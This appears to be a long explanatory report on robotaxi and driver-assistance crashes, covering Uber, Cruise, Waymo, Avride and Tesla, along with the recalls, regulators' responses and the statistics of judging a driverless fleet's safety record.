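On 26 March 2018, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's tests. In a letter to the company, he called the Tempe crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet Arizona's expectation that testers put public safety first. He set no conditions for a return. The NTSB had not yet published its preliminary report, so he was acting on the death and a video of the crash. Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, and in May it closed its Arizona operation permanently.

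Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December, with authorisation from Pennsylvania's transport department. Its cars drove a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, in daylight and good weather, with two employees in each car. Uber had by then changed the tracking and braking rules that failed in Tempe, but the NTSB did not adopt its findings on the cause of the crash for another 11 months.

The limits on where and how the cars drove made safety depend less on whether the new software worked. A car at 25 mph needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 44 mph, the speed in Tempe, and the second employee could watch the road full time. But a slow loop in daylight was a poor test of the repair, because the software had failed at night on a fast road.

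### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street against the signal at Market Street. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an unoccupied Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

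Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the crash, worked out most of the sequence from the car's data. Just before the impact, the sensors that detect objects had a view of little more than the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly registered a collision at the side of the car. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a side collision so that they would not block traffic. The car stopped the second time because it detected an imbalance among its wheels, not because it had detected a person underneath.

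A camera on the car's left side had her legs in view throughout, but Exponent found that the software detected them briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, argued in a 2024 paper that a careful driver would also have slowed earlier, on seeing a pedestrian in the crosswalk ahead.

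How Cruise reported the dragging became a second scandal. Its staff met city, state and federal officials the day after the crash and set out to show them a video of it. California's DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging that followed. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

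On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for testing without a safety operator. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the full video and "let the video speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had probably interrupted it in some meetings. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials, yet those who attended did not describe it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not find that those who attended had meant to deceive anyone.

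The firm was working for Cruise, and prosecutors later reached a harsher result. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal that deferred prosecution for three years. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports, and California's utilities commission $112,500 for withholding information. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise.

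The repair was fairly simple. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The DMV had told Cruise what steps it would have to take, but did not restore the permits. A regulator that cannot examine the software itself has to judge such steps largely on the company's evidence, and the DMV had reason to distrust evidence from Cruise.

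Cruise resumed testing in Arizona and Texas in 2024 with safety operators and no passengers. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the cost and growing competition. A paper from the California State Assembly describes Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without an operator.

### Waymo and the school buses

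Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too soon. No collisions resulted, but Austin's school district wrote that one car had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

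Waymo explained the fault unusually clearly in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses, so a waiting car might move off if the software classified it as blocking a bus. This caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it.

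Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while looking into a rise in such passes, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same month. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after the repair was complete. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying still.

The district was not convinced that the repair had worked. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, it had asked Waymo to stop driving near its schools while buses were loading and unloading. It also reported that five of the violations came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the software was fixed. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the update took another 12 days to reach the whole fleet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software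 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service.

An empty Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, so the old software cannot explain the incident. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car first stopped for the bus, which was picking up students on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

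The car stopped and sent an appropriate query about a bus with strobing red lights, but received a wrong answer and drove past. This failure did not come from the rule that Waymo had repaired. Investigators still have to explain why the software needed to send the query and why one wrong answer was enough to make the car pass the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess the repair and look for the causes of the later incidents. If it finds the repair was inadequate, it can press Waymo for another recall.

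"Most" is hard to interpret without the numbers, which NHTSA has kept confidential. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, while the period since then covers most of one school year and the start of another. If Waymo's cars had passed 10 buses in those two months and 15 in the next nine months of school, most of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds.

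Waymo's own figure is also hard to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the company told reporters that it had received no citations since March. A car gets a citation only if someone records the offence and pursues it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it, and how many of those they passed.

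### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some safeguards in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo stopped all freeway rides the next day.

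In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the roadworks. If the software recognised the roadworks but ranked another hazard higher, engineers can find the ranking and change it. A failure to recognise them would probably come from a trained model, and the filing does not explain the model's output.

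The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo updated the software to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down when a car might be in one. The company also improved how it handles planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. Waymo's cars began driving on freeways again on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of the service on 29 July.

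The repair failed on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past police cars running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes so workers can clear the road ahead. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

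California's DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, though its taxis could continue on ordinary streets. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the DMV cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work that followed the May incidents. The freeway ban did not become public until 17 November.

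To return, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has not said publicly how many closures the cars must handle correctly, or whether it will run its own tests. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether a decision to lift the restriction is justified.

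Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority, while it reviewed its performance. In early December the pause was still in force and the company had set no date for ending it (Faisal, 2026, *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum*).

Waymo had taken a similar approach to floods that spring. On faster roads, its cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop. Waymo had no final repair when it filed that recall in May, but NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that the company had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could go. Later that month, Waymo paused service in Atlanta over flooding, and in Dallas and Houston during severe weather, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026). A company can limit a danger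 this way before it knows how to correct the software, as long as it can predict where the danger will be. Forecasts help it do this for floods, but emergency roadworks may not be on any map.

### Avride and Tesla

Avride, a developer that works with Uber, tests its automated driving system in Texas with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury. According to The Machine Record, an online register of such incidents, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down for slow or stopped ones, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA suggested that the cars might be both too assertive and not competent enough. Avride answered that its rate of incidents for the distance driven had fallen steadily.

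On 20 August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because they might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, and promised to update them all by the end of the month. This description clearly covers the first kind of crash on NHTSA's list, but it does not obviously cover crashes with stationary objects. The same update may have dealt with those too, or Avride may have left them for later. The falling rate of incidents does not show which, because total crashes can fall while one type continues.

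NHTSA has taken longer over Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver assistance system. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The agency aims to finish the first stage of an investigation in eight months, but it took about a year and a half to move this one up to an engineering analysis, in spring 2026. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars and could end in a recall, the Associated Press reported.

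NHTSA is concerned that FSD did not alert drivers to take over when visibility was poor. Investigators can test this by driving cars into artificial fog on a track and noting when the warning comes, without working out how the network processes a blurred image. If the warning comes too late, the agency has a case for a recall. The agency will find it harder to decide how many kinds of fog, dust and glare Tesla's repair must handle.

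A separate investigation, opened in 2025, initially covered 58 incidents in which Teslas using the system reportedly broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

NHTSA has doubted one of Tesla's repairs before. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars to strengthen the way Autopilot, its older driver assistance system, checked that drivers were paying attention. Four months later, the agency opened a recall query because updated cars were still crashing. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it.

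### Why is a software repair hard to check?

A mechanic who replaces a cracked brake hose can see that the new one is sound. An engineer who changes driving software has to judge from the car's behaviour whether the fault has gone, and a rare fault can seem to have gone when it has not. Suppose a car's old software wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 500. After an update, the fleet meets 500 buses and stops properly for all of them. If the update did nothing at all, the chance of that result would still be:

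(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The fleet would need to meet about 1,500 buses without a mistake to bring that chance down to 5 percent. For a fault as rare as the one Cruise described, which might recur once in 10 million miles or more, a company would have to drive at least 30 million miles to get the same assurance from road driving alone.

Miles can also be the wrong measure of a repair. The 13 freeway entries that Waymo dated in its recall filing happened on only three days, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. A few trips past each of a hundred different sets of cones would therefore test the repair better than thousands of trips past one set. The November entries came about 14 weeks after Waymo resumed freeway rides, and it is not known how many unfamiliar closures its cars encountered in that time.

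Engineers can test a repair faster by staging the situation on a track or in simulation. They can hire a school bus and have the car approach it a thousand times, in rain, at dusk or with a lorry in the way. But they have to know what triggers the fault first. Cruise's engineers could stage the case of a person under the car only after they had seen it happen.

Regulators can also replay the recorded failures through the new software. But if engineers used those recordings to design or train the repair, success shows little more than that the software can now handle those scenes. A better test uses recordings that a separate team has kept from the engineers.

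A repair can also work as intended and still be too narrow. Waymo's school bus update changed what the software did after it identified a bus as loading, but the car in Austin went wrong because a human told it that the bus was not loading. The freeway update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo wrote that this applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280, because police there were slowing traffic so that workers could clear crash debris.

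Third, changing one behaviour can disturb another. Waymo's school bus fault began this way, when a new prediction method meant that an old, previously harmless feature led cars to drive past children. With written rules, engineers can at least look up which other rules use the part they changed. They can't do this after retraining a network, so they have to rerun all their old tests and hope these cover whatever has become worse.

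Some side effects follow directly from the repair. A car made quicker to recognise roadworks may also brake for a single stray cone in fast traffic. When Waymo ranked roadworks above other freeway hazards, it gave those hazards lower relative priority. That may well be the right choice, but a regulator would want to know how the cars now respond to, for instance, debris beside a row of cones.

On its recall form, NHTSA asks how the repaired software differs from the old version, but not for test results. In the school bus filing, Waymo described its testing only with the words "following successful validation". The company did release the update in stages, which is good practice because a new fault would at first affect only some of the cars. NHTSA later sent Waymo detailed questions, including whether the recall sufficiently dealt with the problem, with answers due on 20 January 2026, according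 to CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers. The answers would have been more useful before the update reached every car.

### Acting without a full explanation

Regulators have good reason to act before they have a complete explanation, because people remain at risk in the meantime. On 11 November the DMV knew that driverless cars kept entering closures where people were on foot, and it could act on that without knowing whether the software had missed the cones or ranked them too low. The company has the logs and the engineers, so it makes sense for the regulator to stop the dangerous activity and leave the company to show that it can safely resume.

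An explanation can also be wrong or incomplete. In May, Waymo halted freeway driving until it could find and fix the root causes, and by late June it was satisfied that it had. But in November its cars drove into the Burlingame closure, so Waymo had either missed a cause or not fully fixed one it had found. A regulator can make the same mistake if it accepts a plausible explanation without separate evidence of how the repaired cars behave.

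Acting early can do harm if the regulator is mistaken, but officials can limit that harm by restricting only the activity that went wrong. California's DMV took Waymo off freeways but let it keep running on city streets, whereas it had stopped Cruise's driverless cars altogether. The difference seems fair, because a Cruise car had seriously injured someone and the company had then lost the DMV's trust, while Waymo's problem was confined to one kind of road and nobody has suggested that Waymo hid the incidents.

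Waymo has objected that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. That is true but matters little, because a car moving at speed among road workers can kill someone the first time it hits anyone. Waymo also described the events as "largely isolated", which is difficult to accept after at least 16 entries on four days in seven months, with a recall in between.

The company could more reasonably point out that human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five of them passed the same bus in Austin, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. Nobody proposes banning human drivers because of it. But the same Waymo software drives thousands of cars, so a fault in it is more urgent than one person's mistake. The company may also be able to correct the fault in every car within days, which no regulator can do with human drivers.

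Restrictions may also push passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo says its cars, when carrying passengers without a human driver, have had 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. It was providing more than half a million rides a week in November. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reported that some trips take longer and cost more without freeways, so some riders will presumably drive themselves or hail a human driver. If Waymo's figure holds on freeways, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But Waymo had carried passengers on freeways for only about nine months in all, and its overall crash rate comes largely from city streets, where its cars don't encounter closed lanes at 65 mph.

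## Can a good safety record stand in for an explanation?

Waymo calculated its figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes from counts of crashes and miles, without explaining any output of a trained model. A regulator might reasonably approve a fleet's cars on a good enough record alone. But deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can conclude much about its death rate, and the conclusion applies only to the roads it drove on and the software it used.

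### How far must a fleet drive without a death?

Suppose cars with an automated driving system (ADS) are involved in *r* deaths per mile on average, and each death is independent of the others. The chance that the fleet drives *n* miles without a death is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The higher the death rate, the less likely a long run without deaths becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the bound is:

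*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if a fleet drives a given number of miles without a death, we can be about 95% confident that its death rate per mile is below 3 divided by that number. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet needs to drive about 3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million, or 250 million miles, without a death.

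Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's taxis now cover it in roughly 16 months.

A single death raises the bound considerably. The chance of at most one death is e^(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is 4.74. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

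| Deaths in *n* miles | 95 percent upper bound on the death rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 646 million |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires 250 million miles without a death. If its death rate were half the human rate, it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 percent chance of having none.

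Showing a modest improvement takes far longer, because the difference has to stand out from random variation. Suppose human drivers would cause *H* deaths over some distance and the fleet is 20 percent safer, so its expected count is 0.8*H*. The gap is 0.2*H*, and the fleet's count typically varies by about √(0.8*H*). For 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, the gap must be about 2.5 times that variation. *H* must then be about 124 deaths, which at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles means about 10 billion miles. RAND's figure was 11 billion. Waymo would need about 50 years at its recent pace.

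Larger improvements show up much sooner, as do improvements in more common crashes. Most of the useful evidence on driverless cars therefore concerns injuries.

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

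| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the human figures as exact, so they are slightly too narrow. Even so, chance cannot explain reductions this large. The 95 percent reduction is based on only three crashes, but 58 were expected.

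The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

In a separate analysis, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Removing duplicates and unsuitable cases left 736 crashes across all companies. The researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

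Those Waymos had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. The Waymo rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The result is less clear for individual places and types of crash. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It ran into the car in front at 0.09 times the human rate (interval 0.02 to 0.37). For crashes with cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but with only three crashes the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could have been much better or much worse than people. Waymo's own later count of cyclist injuries is more informative because it covers five times the distance.

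IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of the crashes. It could not calculate a rate for any other company because none publishes its driverless miles. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion (Carrier Management, 2026).

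### Comparing crashes without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which would require the missing mileage data. For example, it compares the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path among human drivers and among automated cars. This method can cover every company that reports crashes. It can't show whether automated cars or human drivers crash more often, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

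Jang used a language model to sort the federal crash narratives into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because companies must report far milder crashes than people do, Jang tried several severity cut-offs and accepted only differences that held at every one. Two differences did: crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times).

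In rear-end crashes, automated cars struck the other vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck (interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers this ratio is 1. Jang took the result for automated cars from the coded fields of the reports because the language model was unreliable here. It identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the fields showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Companies write the narratives, and the model's answers had shifted towards the companies' way of describing events.

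The individual crash reports give a similar picture. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone hit it from a different direction. Four had mixed or unclear causes, including the crash with the girl in Santa Monica. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or staying there too long. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

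### How many people have died in crashes with driverless cars?

By mid-March 2026, at least two people in the United States had died in crashes involving a car with no human driver. Both cars were Waymos, and neither hit the person who died. This count excludes Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 because Uber's car had an operator.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. The first death came in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

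The second was in Tempe in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, an empty Waymo with its indicator on was slowing to turn into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist hit its rear left corner and fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph.

The public record does not implicate the Waymo's driving in either crash. The evidence that the driving was not at fault is stronger for San Francisco, where the car was standing still. Waymo's own account of the Tempe crash omits how hard the car braked, which could matter in a rear-end crash.

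There may have been a third fatal crash by the end of June, but probably not more. Waymo counts only three crashes with a serious injury or death, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. The count leaves out freeway crashes and those for which Waymo could not get a police report. China is harder to assess. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, has announced over 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about such crashes.

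Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million miles, well below the national rate of 1.2. But the upper bound of 6.30 deaths over the same distance gives a rate of 2.3, so Waymo's true rate could still be higher than the national one.

The national rate counts people killed, while Waymo's record counts every fatal crash involving its cars, so the IIHS data offer a closer match. On ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, six fatal crashes would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, or three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but one more fatal crash could change the picture, and Waymo itself says it has not driven enough miles to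 test its effect on deaths.

Counting only deaths that the car's driving caused would give Waymo none, with an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human figure would then have to come down too, because it includes drivers who were waiting at a light when someone hit them.

### Are the two sides comparable?

Companies must report far more minor crashes than human drivers do, which mostly makes automated cars look worse. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. IIHS dealt with this by reading the crash narratives. Waymo instead focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and raises the human injury figure to account for the 32 percent that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

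Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, a rule that may work in its favour. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain, but the crash isn't counted under the rule because nothing touched the Waymo. The company replies that police data also leave out vehicles that nobody hits. The rule is consistent in that respect, but if Waymo's typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place, it leaves out a larger share of Waymo's mistakes than of other drivers' mistakes.

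The injury figures for driverless cars also look better because about half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimated that this explains about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, so it cannot explain the equally large reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag.

Roads and weather are harder to match. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers, and it adjusts for location but not for time of day. The five areas it covers get little snow. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow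 streets. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, when driving is more dangerous. Nobody has the mileage data to correct for these differences.

These problems could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but they are unlikely to remove it. To remove it, they would together have to make the human figure for injury crashes more than five times too high. The records from Waymo's cities therefore support a strong conclusion about ordinary streets there, but almost no conclusion about icy roads or freeway closures.

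The comparison also includes all actual drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues write that having a lower crash rate than these drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe". A careful and competent driver, the standard in British law, would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash.

Another objection is that the streets have not become safer where Waymo operates. Streetsblog NYC (2026) pointed out that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. These totals are a poor test of Waymo's driving because people still do nearly all of the driving. In the areas and years that IIHS studied, people drove more than 4,000 miles for every mile a Waymo drove. The objection is fairer against the expectation that robotaxis will soon cut a city's road deaths.

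### Tesla's figures

Tesla's best-known safety figures are for driver assistance, so they measure the driver and the software together. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, against a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. That would make driving with Autopilot about nine times as safe.

Critics object that drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. To take invented figures, suppose cars crash once every 5 million miles on motorways and once every 1 million in town, whether or not the software is steering. If people do 90 percent of their assisted driving on motorways and 80 percent of their unassisted driving in town, they will crash once every 3.6 million miles with the system on and once every 1.2 million with it off. The system would look three times as safe even though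 it had no effect on crashes.

Tesla also counts mainly crashes in which an airbag or a similar restraint deployed, while police data include many milder ones. Its cars are newer than average, too. The company partly addresses the age difference with a figure for its own cars driven without Autopilot, one crash per 993,000 miles, but that figure does not correct for the type of road.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show what the software can do alone. If a driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the trip still counts as crash-free miles for Autopilot. A low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that drivers are good at catching them, and only the first would justify removing the driver.

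Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are a separate case because they use an ADS, though the early ones generally carried an employee as a safety monitor. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reported 14 crashes between the launch in summer 2025 and January 2026, a rate nearly four times that of human drivers. DSHR's Blog's *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) discussed the same calculation, which Electrek had made. Gioino (2026) noted in Fortune that the crash rate for human drivers came from Tesla.

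This comparison is unfair to Tesla, much as Tesla's own comparison is unfair to other drivers. The 14 crashes include one with a lorry at 4 mph and one with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. IIHS judged that only 22 percent of other companies' reported crashes would have reached the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of the 14 would remain, and its crash rate would be close to the rate of police-reported human crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could easily be half or twice that. Tesla could help settle the question by publishing its mileage and the crash narratives it redacts.

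### Old miles and new software

Waymo's mileage total combines every version of its software. The company changes that software often, and a new release has no record of its own. The total was 127 million miles in September 2025, according to Understanding AI, and 170.7 million that December, according to Waymo. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million more in the next six months, so more than half of the miles date from after September 2025.

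If Waymo replaced a version after two months, that version would have driven about 33 million miles at the recent pace. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on its death rate would be 9 per 100 million miles, more than seven times the national rate. A single version is therefore unlikely to drive enough miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the national rate.

Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool different versions, as they did for automatic emergency braking, and that it tests each release before using it. The pooled record offers some support for that process. Studies of its cars in 2017, 2024 and 2026 found crash rates 64, 55 and 68 percent below human drivers' rates, although the software changed a great deal in between. Repeated safe releases justify some confidence in the next one, but less than if the software had stayed the same. For instance, an ordinary update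 in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault.

### What an average can hide

The school-bus failures caused no collisions, so they did not appear in Waymo's crash figures. A fault that does cause crashes can be almost as hard to see in those figures. Suppose one in 500 road deaths happens near a stopped school bus, and a fleet is ten times as dangerous as human drivers there but 80 percent safer everywhere else. Its overall death rate would be 0.998 × 0.2 + 0.002 × 10, or about 0.22 times the human rate. A regulator who looked only at that total would approve the fleet because it is 78 percent safer than human drivers on average.

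Breaking the figures down helps only if someone chooses the right category. Waymo publishes figures for 11 types of crash, but none is specific to school buses or roadworks. Categories that narrow would also contain too few crashes to draw conclusions from.

The rule of three also assumes that deaths are independent, which is roughly true of human drivers but less so of thousands of cars running the same software. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could drive 250 million miles without a death and then have several in one evening because of a bad update or a failed server. The earlier miles would have given little warning, since they didn't include the condition that made the cars fail together.

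## Should a system be approved if its failures cannot be explained?

A good crash record can't rule out a fault that appears only in situations the cars have not yet encountered, so some engineers want explanations as well. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls explainability "a central requirement" and lists regulators, lawyers and investigators among the people who need it. Yet regulators in several countries have allowed cars on the road without knowing why the cars' trained models produce their outputs.

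### The case for requiring an explanation

Supporters of requiring failures to be explainable argue that without knowing what caused a fault, nobody can tell whether it will recur, whether a repair has worked or who is responsible.

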